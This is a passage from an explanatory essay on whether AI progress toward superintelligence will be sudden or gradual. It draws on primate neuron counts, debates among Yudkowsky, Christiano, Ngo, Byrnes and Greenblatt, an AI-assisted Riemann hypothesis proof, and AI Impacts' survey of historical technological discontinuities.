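
| Species | Neurons in the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Macaque | 6.4 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion |
| *Australopithecus* and its relative *Paranthropus* | 27–35 billion |
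| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 billion |
| Living humans | 86 billion |

These numbers support the second premise. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, arranged in much the same way. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation that lengthened growth before birth may explain part of the difference.

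Neuron counts fit less well with the idea that a modest increase in brainpower brings a huge increase in power. Chimpanzees have more than four times as many neurons as macaques, a larger ratio than the one between humans and chimpanzees, yet their advantage over macaques is much smaller than ours over chimpanzees. *Homo erectus* had more than twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee and survived for well over a million years, during which its stone tools changed little.

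The table also bears on Yudkowsky's argument that if intelligence had become ever harder to improve, other species should have nearly caught up with ours. Some apparently did. Neanderthals had about as many neurons as we do, but they died out around 40,000 years ago. The gap between us and other living species looks so wide partly because every species in between is extinct.

The number of neurons in the whole brain may also be the wrong measure. Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans would have more neurons than any other animal, but an African elephant turned out to have even more, at 257 billion. According to *The elephant brain in numbers*, only 5.6 billion of these are in the cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and thought. The chimpanzee cortex has about 8 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion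 for the human cortex.

In each of the three studies, some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others. The lowest human count was 7.2 billion, slightly below the estimate for chimpanzees. Researchers used different methods, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the person with the lowest count presumably still thought like a human. How the neurons connect and what the brain learns must therefore matter a great deal too.

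Researchers also disagree about how much the brain's design changed. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps with planning and self-control. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's old estimate that this region makes up nearly 30 percent of the human cortex and 17 percent of the chimpanzee's. But Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, counted cells and found that the region holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Both findings could be right, because a region can take up more space without holding a larger share of the neurons.

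### Apes, children and the case for a difference in kind

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right and the orangutans 59 percent. On social problems, such as copying a solution or understanding a pointing finger, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes about 35 percent.

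At that age, then, children are not obviously better than chimpanzees at reasoning about objects, but they are much better at learning from others. The comparison is somewhat unfair because people ran the tests, so the apes had to learn from another species. It is also weak evidence about adults.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that human minds differ from animal minds in kind. On their account, many animals notice relations between things they can perceive, but only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, seeing that a glove is to a hand as a sock is to a foot requires comparing two relations that have nothing visible in common. Penn and his co-authors think this ability underlies much of what is special about human thought, including language and explanations based on unseen causes.

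The linguist Noam Chomsky has proposed an even more sudden change, in which a single mutation gave some ancestor an operation that joins two elements into a unit. That unit can then be joined to another element. For example, joining "eat" to "seeds" and then "birds" to the result gives "birds eat seeds". Repeating the operation gives sentences of any length. An ancestor could not have had half of this operation, so if grammar depends on it, grammar arrived in a leap.

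Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, reject both theories. They think humans gained general capacity, the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They object that each theory of a single special ability explains one field and neglects the others. They add that humans also do better than other animals at simple tasks such as remembering objects or sequences, which a new grammatical ability would not explain.

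If they are right, animals should partly succeed at supposedly human tasks and fail as the tasks grow, and animals often do. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned by watching how to open a puzzle box in one or two stages, but only the children, who were three to four years old, copied a three-stage solution. Chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" could match relations to relations. Macaques learned to group symbols hierarchically, as people do, but needed extra training. People have limits too, and most get lost when a sentence has two clauses nested inside it, as in "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died".

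More capacity can also make something new possible. Comparing two relations, such as glove to hand and sock to foot, means keeping four things in mind. A mind that can hold only three cannot make the comparison until it gains room for a fourth. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that a difference in degree between brains produced differences in kind between thoughts.

This explains more of the evidence than either rival, though not all of it. Penn and his co-authors' standard objection is that partial success is weak evidence if an animal can pass the test by some simpler method. Herrmann's results are also hard for a theory of general capacity to explain, because the children were ahead on one half of the tests but not the other. Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that social learning needs more capacity than solitary learning, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. That is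 plausible, but they note that researchers have rarely compared the two kinds of learning across species.

Perhaps no single ability sets humans apart. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, suggest that even if each human ability exists in some other species, humans may be the only species that has them all.

These theories lead to different forecasts. If Chomsky is right about grammar, general intelligence might also be all or nothing, as Deutsch and Ruthenis believe. On the capacity theory, larger systems would cross many small thresholds, one for each kind of task, and there is no reason to expect them to cross all the thresholds at once.

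### Brains or culture

Modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago, farming began about 12,000 years ago, and modern science is about 400 years old. A new kind of brain cannot explain the rise of farming and science, because genes spread too slowly. By Yudkowsky's formula, a gene that gives its carriers 3 percent more surviving offspring takes about 875 generations to spread through half a million people, or almost 22,000 years at 25 years a generation. Some genes did spread in the farming era, such as those that let adults digest milk, but only about sixteen generations have passed since the rise of science.

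The delay would be shorter if the mind finished evolving late. *Is Reduced Visual Processing the Price of Language?* speculates that full language emerged long after our species did, which would explain more than 200,000 years of slow change. But a long gap would remain. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, a 2026 study, examined sequences of signs that hunter-gatherers made in Central Europe. The sequences could carry about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing used in Mesopotamia more than 5,000 years ago. People seem to have had the mental capacity for such a system some 35,000 years before anyone used one to keep accounts.

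Most of the achievements in the third premise therefore came from accumulated knowledge. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes more from sharing information across communities and generations than from any individual's intelligence.

A simple model separates the effect of inventing skills from the effect of passing them on. Suppose each generation invents five skills and passes on a fraction *p* of all the skills it has. The number of skills levels off at 5/(1 − *p*), when losses equal inventions. That is 10 skills if *p* is 50 percent, 50 at 90 percent and 500 at 99 percent. Doubling everyone's inventiveness only doubles the total, but raising *p* from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten.

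A modest improvement in how well individuals learn from one another could thus enormously increase what they achieve, which is the fourth premise. The increase would be slow, though. If *p* were 99.9 percent, the total would level off at 5,000 skills, but a population starting from nothing would take about 17,000 years to reach half that number.

Individual intelligence still matters, because nobody can pass on a skill that the learner cannot grasp. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between brains, and notes the natural reply that they would probably not understand linear algebra even in a million years. He also warns against counting the same success twice, because the more of the Moon landing one credits to writing and large populations, the less one can credit to a better brain.

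### Was evolution trying to build scientists?

Christiano objects to the last premise. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* contains the best-known reply to the comparison with chimpanzees. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the essay as reviving older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes it at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

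Christiano notes that natural selection favored chimpanzees that survived and reproduced in their own surroundings, which had little to do with technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Since chimpanzees weren't selected for these abilities, he argues, it shouldn't be surprising if a few simple changes to a chimpanzee would greatly improve its abilities in these areas.

When our ancestors' circumstances changed and these skills became useful, selection improved them rapidly. The change would have looked gradual in terms of fitness, which is what evolution selects for, but sudden in terms of technology. Similarly, a fit runner who takes up swimming may improve very fast at first, though her physical fitness has hardly changed. Christiano adds that knowledge mainly benefits groups, while selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know.

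AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along. If some simple change makes AI much more useful, Christiano expects developers to find it while their systems are still weak and then improve on it. In his words, "progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear".

Someone who expects a sudden leap can accept this account of evolution and still point out that the simple change exists. Whatever selection was favoring, it produced a design that works far beyond the problems it evolved for. As Yudkowsky notes, people write software with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. Developers might also find such a design, and its effects would not depend on what they had been looking for. Christiano's reply holds only if early, weak versions of the design are already useful enough for developers to notice and pursue.

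### Could developers aim at the wrong thing?

Ngo doubts that this requirement is safe to assume. He asks why no other animal has anything close to human culture, and gives rough probabilities for three explanations. He gives 45 percent to the one most favorable to Christiano, that culture would help other animals but selection does not directly favor it. Language, for instance, requires both a speaker and a listener, and the speaker may lie. But many animals have evolved to help their relatives despite similar obstacles, so Ngo finds it odd that culture did not start in the same way.

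He puts 40 percent on the possibility that culture is of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. He cites work by Lewis and Laland on copying. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90 to 95 percent, the expected length of a chain of learners doubles from 10 to 20. Steady improvement in memory or attention could then make culture suddenly worthwhile, even if something had been selecting for culture from the start. He puts the remaining 15 percent on the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for other animals to acquire.

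Ngo also argues that developers can overlook a simple and powerful idea for a long time, as many did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. If computing power keeps growing in the meantime, the idea may have a much larger effect once somebody tries it. Developers may also be unable to specify the ability they want, so they reward what they can measure and hope it carries over to other work, a problem Ngo calls "capabilities misspecification". He put only a 30 percent probability on people continually pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He still moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff, because he considered the whole line of argument speculative.

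The best answer to Ngo is that Christiano's argument does not require developers to be clever. Evolution missed culture because it was selecting for something else, but developers who always kept whichever system was more useful would be selecting for usefulness, even if they had no foresight. Ngo himself mentions another reason for smooth progress. An animal that is good at only half of what it needs to do will die, but an AI that does half of a job well is worth paying for because people can fill the gaps in its abilities.

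Neither answer helps if the important improvement lies in a direction that nobody tries. But for an oversight to cause a large jump, it has to last a long time and be easy to correct, and correcting it has to bring a large improvement immediately. The history of LLMs partly supports both sides. Developers trained early LLMs to predict text and got many useful abilities they had not specified, as Ngo would expect. Within a few years they had noticed those abilities and were training models for them directly, which fits Christiano's view.

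### How copying changes the comparison

The lesson for AI depends on whether brains or culture made humans so capable. If it was brains, a small improvement to one AI system could make that system far more capable on its own, possibly within a single training run. If it was culture, the improvement matters because it lets knowledge build up, which took many thousands of years among humans.

LLMs do not have to repeat that process, because their training gives them much of what people have written down. A slightly better model therefore does not gain a store of knowledge that its predecessor lacked, as our ancestors did with culture. This removes one source of a leap, but a better mind could also use all of that knowledge at once, without waiting for it to accumulate.

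Humans also had to get around a bottleneck that AI training lacks. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it, because genes do not record what a brain has learned. Culture let each generation pass on much more of what it had learned, and our ancestors' abilities grew much faster than genes alone could have improved them. Some people expect a similar break in AI, in which training produces something inside the system that improves much faster than training can improve it. Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Training changes the weights directly, and developers can keep those weights and build on them, so there is no comparable bottleneck to remove.

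Yudkowsky thinks AI could still share knowledge much better than people do. A person needs years to teach a skill, and the student learns it imperfectly. Copies of an AI start with identical abilities, so a developer with one AI as capable as Einstein could have thousands. He says humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold for accumulating knowledge.

He also states the objection that going from no accumulation to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. His evidence against it is the printing press, which came long after speech and writing yet seems to have brought larger gains than either. That is only one case, and the press came shortly before many other changes in Europe, so it is hard to say how much of the gain it caused.

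Copying a model also differs from accumulating knowledge. A thousand copies start with the same knowledge. Their weights normally stay fixed in use, so what one copy learns does not carry over to the others until developers train a new version on it. If developers did that every three months, AI would go through a hundred rounds of learning and passing on knowledge in one human generation of 25 years.

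The gain could be sudden or gradual. A company that kept its model fixed for years and then began to pool the experience of millions of copies might see an abrupt improvement. If a company instead shortened the time between versions from a year to a month and then to a week, its progress would speed up gradually.

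## The argument that a simple learning algorithm is still undiscovered

Byrnes also bases his forecast of a leap on the human brain, but he focuses more on how it learns than on how quickly it evolved. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that the brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a powerful learning method that LLMs lack and nobody has worked out. Ruthenis thinks a core of general intelligence could form inside an LLM during training, but Byrnes thinks no amount of further training will turn an LLM into a superintelligence, so somebody will have to invent a different kind of AI.

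### One algorithm for the whole cortex

The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards the whole cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts with random settings and learns from experience to see, speak, move and reason, with help from other parts of the brain. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every area of the cortex works in the same basic way, and later experiments partly supported him. In one, Mriganka Sur's laboratory redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the area that normally handles hearing. That area developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although their arrangement was less orderly.

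The genome is also too small to list what an adult brain knows. Its roughly three billion letters, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, and recording one bit about each would take 12,500 gigabytes, more than 16,000 times as much. Genes can specify instincts and a way of learning, but most of the detail must come from other sources, mainly experience.

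This one brain design, without modification, produced farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. With the same design, a person can learn industrial design or how to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, and a robot pilot gets much better within hours. Many researchers expect future AI systems to carry out a research project before they can work in a new field, but Byrnes expects one AI design to learn each field as a person does, without such a project.

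Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes says that if one were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that does everything the cortex does, but so far they have built only toy simulations. He concludes that a very different learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

If thinking is computation, the brain shows that some such algorithm exists, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. A program of 750 megabytes would be large, while a few hundred lines of code are enough to train a basic LLM. Mice also have a six-layered cortex, so if the cortex is what matters, a small version of it produces only a mouse's abilities. That could support Byrnes's argument, since engineers who had built the equivalent of a mouse brain might only have to enlarge it. But then most of the gain in ability from mouse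 to human would come from scale, which has also driven much of the progress in LLMs.

People may also have found the algorithm already without recognizing it. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cited Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, for the view that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several newer network designs match the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, but don't substantially beat it. This suggests that the limit is scale rather than a missing idea. Byrnes could answer that these designs share a limit because developers train them all to predict text.

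### Why he thinks LLMs lack it

Byrnes says LLMs get almost all their power from imitating human writing. This gives them impressive abilities quickly, but he expects those abilities to level off near what people already know. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she notices her confusion and asks what he means, whereas an LLM in training simply becomes more likely to produce Bob's words in a similar context. Byrnes also points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created when nobody around them used a full sign language. An LLM trained on text without any grammar would not invent a grammar.

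He expects the undiscovered kind of AI to be more like AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It had no human games to copy, so it had to improve from random moves, but after it reached the level of a skilled person, it needed little extra work to become far better.

LLMs are now also trained on problems with checkable answers, which is closer to how AlphaZero learned than imitation is. But Byrnes still thought in 2026 that LLMs get most of their abilities from imitation, and that this extra training mainly improves how they use those abilities.

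### Three small numbers

Byrnes gives three estimates, which he presents as guesses. Two cover the stretch that begins when a new kind of AI is clearly relevant to AGI and ends at superintelligence. By "clearly relevant" he means that the AI does impressive things that LLMs can't, and that many people see it as a path to AGI.

| Quantity | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware to train a human-level AGI from scratch | About one consumer gaming card | His view of which computations the brain performs |
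| Research from "clearly relevant" to superintelligence | 0–30 person-years | The hardest problems come before "clearly relevant" |
| Calendar time for the same stretch | 0–2 years | Little research is left, and each training run takes weeks |

The hardware estimate is the least developed in the essay. Byrnes notes that older and newer kinds of network already get different results from the same amount of computing, so LLM trends are a poor guide to a new kind of AI. He expects it to need a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, a common data-center chip, perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed and would finish in 23 days. A good gaming card is perhaps fifty times slower than the ten chips together and would need about three years. Byrnes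 expects researchers to use something like the ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. One commenter put the computing in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times the 2 × 10²² figure, but even that would have cost only about $200,000 in 2025.

The research estimate follows from the comparison with AlphaZero. An LLM can become useful by copying people and then get stuck, whereas a system that does not copy has to solve the problem of learning before it is useful at all. Byrnes sees many easy ways to improve such a system once it can match people. Developers could add artificial neurons, run it faster, and make copies and merge what they learn. If the developers got stuck, they could look for tricks in about 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain.

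He therefore puts the calendar time at two years at most. It could be almost zero, because a single training run might pass both points within the same week. But he does not expect the process to start soon. In 2025 he thought the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

His leap needs no recursive self-improvement. Bostrom describes the speed of AI progress as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance,

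where optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI and recalcitrance is how strongly AI resists improvement. The authors of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, think the gap to superintelligence takes millions of person-years of research. Ten thousand researchers would need a century for each million, so a fast takeoff requires AI systems to do most of the work. Byrnes gets a fast takeoff by making the bottom of the fraction small. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years without help. He allows that AI might do some of the research toward the end, but this would only shorten a period that is already short. He thinks Yudkowsky puts too much weight on self-improvement, because an AI that is good enough at AI research has already passed the decisive point.

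### Insight against content in 2008

This dispute is older than LLMs. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one small team could build an AI that suddenly outgrew everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work might be enough. Hanson thought a mind's power comes mostly from content, a huge stock of knowledge, skills and specialized methods that each help a little. He admired Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. Lenat believed that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. If Hanson was right, no team could leap ahead by itself, because it would need content that many other groups were producing and could trade with one another.

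LLMs partly fit both views. Their learning method is short and general, as Yudkowsky would have hoped, and Cyc's millions of handwritten rules never produced general intelligence. But LLMs needed trillions of words of human content, and a large industry built them, which is closer to Hanson's view.

Byrnes sides with Yudkowsky because he thinks a good enough learner can acquire content for itself. A superintelligence that knew nothing about cryptocurrency could spend a day reading and experimenting with the code, which at its speed would amount to months or years of study. That is plausible for knowledge people can find in books or test on a computer. But in biology, cells take days to grow however fast the scientist thinks, so content would accumulate more slowly.

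### Would somebody have found it already?

Byrnes associates Christiano with the objection that if a far better kind of AI were possible, somebody would probably have found it already, because its inventor could make a fortune. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely improve suddenly in ways that people could have achieved years earlier, but he gives exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. Researchers were confused about it for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

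The examples show that people can overlook a simple idea, but not that they often do. Far more people have been trying to improve AI than ever tried to improve suitcases. But most of the money in AI now goes to LLMs, so people have searched less hard for other approaches than the size of the industry suggests.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a stronger objection in a reply to the essay. He thinks researchers would first build a weaker version of the new method, perhaps attach it to LLMs, and run it on a huge cluster of chips to make up for its faults. He expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and expects the weaker version to automate large parts of AI research. A simple core would not rule out this gradual progress, because LLMs took years of research to reach their present level even though he thinks a 30-page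 guide could explain their core.

Byrnes had argued that a gradual takeoff requires some obstacle that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he could not think of one. Greenblatt answers that the first version might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain to match the best human experts, and that closing this efficiency gap would take time.

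Greenblatt's own figures show why the efficiency of the first working version matters. He measures ability in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people differ. He roughly estimates that in Go, a skilled player is 2 above the middle player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above. He expects that when AI matches top humans, ten times as much computing will add about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, closing the gap of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 40,000 times as much computing. If a skilled AI fit on one gaming card, a rich company could buy 40,000 cards and cross the gap in weeks, but if it already filled a data center, nobody could quickly build 40,000 more. The dispute depends largely on this efficiency, and neither man has direct evidence about it.

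Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether the new method would combine well with imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could add imitation to get useful results earlier, which would make the takeoff more gradual. Byrnes replies that imitation would get in the way, just as a reflex to repeat whatever someone else said would hinder a person's understanding. He compares LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players. Greenblatt points out that those earlier programs played quite well. If the comparison holds, LLMs will be doing a large share of human work before the new AI overtakes them, and the leap will start from a much higher level than Byrnes describes.

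Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's algorithm contains, say, twenty innovations, each must have helped when it appeared, so an AI with only some of them should already be useful. A third commenter answered that people who copy a finished design may not follow the order in which it developed. Engineers arrived at the modern steam engine through a series of cruder ones, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

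Byrnes replied that the early versions might work a little but would not impress anyone, because LLMs could already do the same things better. This makes his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years easier to defend, because the better LLMs become, the later the new AI counts as "clearly relevant". Better LLMs also make the leap smaller, because a new kind of AI that overtakes them raises the best available ability by less than one that overtakes weak LLMs.

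### What progress in LLMs has consisted of

Greenblatt's reply assumes that AI methods improve through years of accumulated research. An earlier estimate seemed to support this. It found that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result in the first stage of training language models by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from the period by removing them from small models and measuring the loss. Together, they explained less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

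Most of the rest came from innovations that help more as computing grows, according to a summary by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study. Byrnes discusses two of them in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). One was the move to the transformer in 2017 and 2018, and the other was a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against the amount of training text. Suppose the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of ten for models of 2018 size and by a factor of a hundred for models of 2025 size. The usual way of measuring progress would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even if only the scale had changed.

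Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning method have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. He tentatively divides this 600-fold drop into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from adapting the software to the chips and 8 from better training data.

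In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* that connects this history to takeoff. He considers it somewhat misleading to say that LLMs improved through a long series of algorithmic gains. To the extent that they did, he thinks the cause was their dependence on data and computing, which the new kind of AI he describes would not share. He believes that researchers who take up a new method quickly get close to the best it can do. Christiano has used a similar idea to argue for gradual progress, but Byrnes concludes that if the new method's limit is superintelligence, AI will reach that level soon after researchers take up the method.

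He calls this history weak evidence and says he has never trained an LLM. His tenfold figure also leaves out training on problems with checkable answers, which he treats separately because its effect is hard to express as a gain in efficiency. That training made LLMs much better at mathematics, so leaving it out makes their progress seem to depend more on one big idea than it did.

Even a big idea can have gradual effects. The transformer's advantage grew over several years because companies had to build the data centers to exploit it. A new idea of similar importance could now spread faster because the data centers already exist. Byrnes's case for an abrupt rise depends more on whether the hardware is ready when somebody finds the next big idea than on whether there is one left to find.

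### After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes's other example of a hidden answer was the Riemann hypothesis. A proof would earn $1 million and lasting fame, but nobody had found one. He said this did not show that the proof must be extraordinarily complicated, because many proofs that are elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to find. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's LLM, Claude.

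The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is long. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts it at 17.4 million lines of code for a proof checker. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge bets most of it is unnecessary. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

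Byrnes's narrow point still holds, since a short proof may exist. But the analogy now supports his opponents more than him, because a huge, untidy answer came before any elegant one. Byrnes describes LLMs similarly, as a collection of workarounds built with enormous amounts of computing and effort. If intelligence is like the Riemann hypothesis, LLMs could reach superintelligence by a clumsy route while the simple algorithm remains undiscovered.

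The speed of the proof supports him better. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecasting site Metaculus still predicted a solution in the 2040s in July, and one around 2035 just before the announcement. Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result from OpenAI on October 6 and ends with the general form of the hypothesis on November 16, 41 days later. There had been some warning, though. The hypothesis is that certain points all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known that each point is less than 1/2 away from the line, and Aaronson mentions that AI had already reduced this bound to 3/8.

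The proof also suggests that Byrnes underestimated LLMs. He expected them to remain ordinary research aids, comparable to a search engine, and not to become researchers themselves. One could defend his estimate by saying that a person led the work. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided Claude for months and argues that an AGI would not have needed him. Alpöge did choose the approach, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For the invariant subspace problem, an AI model found the argument and people only confirmed it.

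Another defense fits what Byrnes wrote earlier in 2026, that AI's new mathematical results were small additions to an enormous body of human ideas, whereas AlphaZero had rebuilt centuries of Go knowledge from nothing. The Riemann proof does extend an older human argument, but Alpöge says it contains far more mathematics than he had ever thought necessary, so the addition no longer seems small. Byrnes's own test, founding a company and running it without help, is still a different kind of task, because nobody can check a business decision the way a computer checks a proof.

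A new learning algorithm is easier to check, since researchers can train a system with it and measure the result. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. LLMs might therefore find Byrnes's missing algorithm. Byrnes doubted this in 2025, but he was not sure it mattered whether they did, because his concern was the world after the discovery.

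Progress in LLMs affects whether discovering such an algorithm would be a discontinuity. Suppose the algorithm brings ten years of progress at the 2025 pace. If LLMs have by then made AI research four times as fast, that is two and a half years of progress at the new pace. The new AI would be just as capable, but it would stand out less from the trend, and several companies with similar LLMs might find the algorithm at about the same time.

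## Whether past technology and AI training show sudden jumps

Deutsch, Ruthenis and Byrnes base their forecasts of a leap on theories of intelligence. Records of other technologies, such as centuries of data on ship sizes and travel speeds, provide separate evidence. Researchers have also sometimes seen an ability appear all at once as a neural network learns.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last revised substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. They called a jump of at least a hundred years large, and called it robust if it clearly broke a well-established trend.

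They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Many came from trends so noisy or sparse that a departure from the trend meant little. Only 14 jumps, caused by ten events, were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
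| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | 500 |
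| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

The size of a jump depends on how one draws the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, a jump equal to 400 years of progress if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But warships had been growing along a curve that rose ever more steeply, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

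Twelve of the 38 trends (32 percent) had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so this is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives two base rates. Such jumps occurred about once per thousand years of a trend, which implies a chance of roughly 1 percent over ten years, and they accounted for about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. The second figure is a better guide for AI, because AI progresses far more in a decade than building heights did in most centuries.

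Counting in years also makes jumps in a fast-moving field look small. If an ability doubles every four months, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or about a billionfold improvement. An advance could transform the economy and still fall short of that. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. One advance in the survey was AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labeling contest in 2012 and drew much of the field to neural networks. It was only a few years ahead of the trend, though the contest had just two years of earlier results to compare it with.

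### How gradual progress produced jumps

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, although airplanes had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but early airplanes could fly only short distances. By 1919 their range had grown enough for a crossing, so the record reflected sixteen years of improvement in airplane speed all at once.

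Missiles followed a similar pattern. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can only travel far if it starts out extremely fast. Any missile able to cross the Atlantic had to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

AI could produce jumps in the same way if a job requires several abilities at once. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which might notice bicycles much better than people do long before it can handle every other part of driving. Bicycle safety might then improve abruptly once cars could drive without people. The group replies that new technology can usually help people before it replaces them, as computers already help people navigate. This reply is weaker for work too fast for people to supervise, because a machine that needs supervision cannot do it at all.

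The survey also suggests that jumps are less common in what people care about most. Grace found 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, and only 0.7 for everything else. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high when the previous record was around one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as other explosives of the same weight, but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. This partly supports Christiano's view that usefulness rises more smoothly than other measures, although useful things can jump too, as the telegraph did.

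Jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees Celsius a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

### Why the survey leaves out first appearances

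AI Impacts excludes measures that start at zero, so the first AGI would not count as a jump in the number of AGIs. A critic could object that this rule begs the question, since AGI would be the first of its kind.

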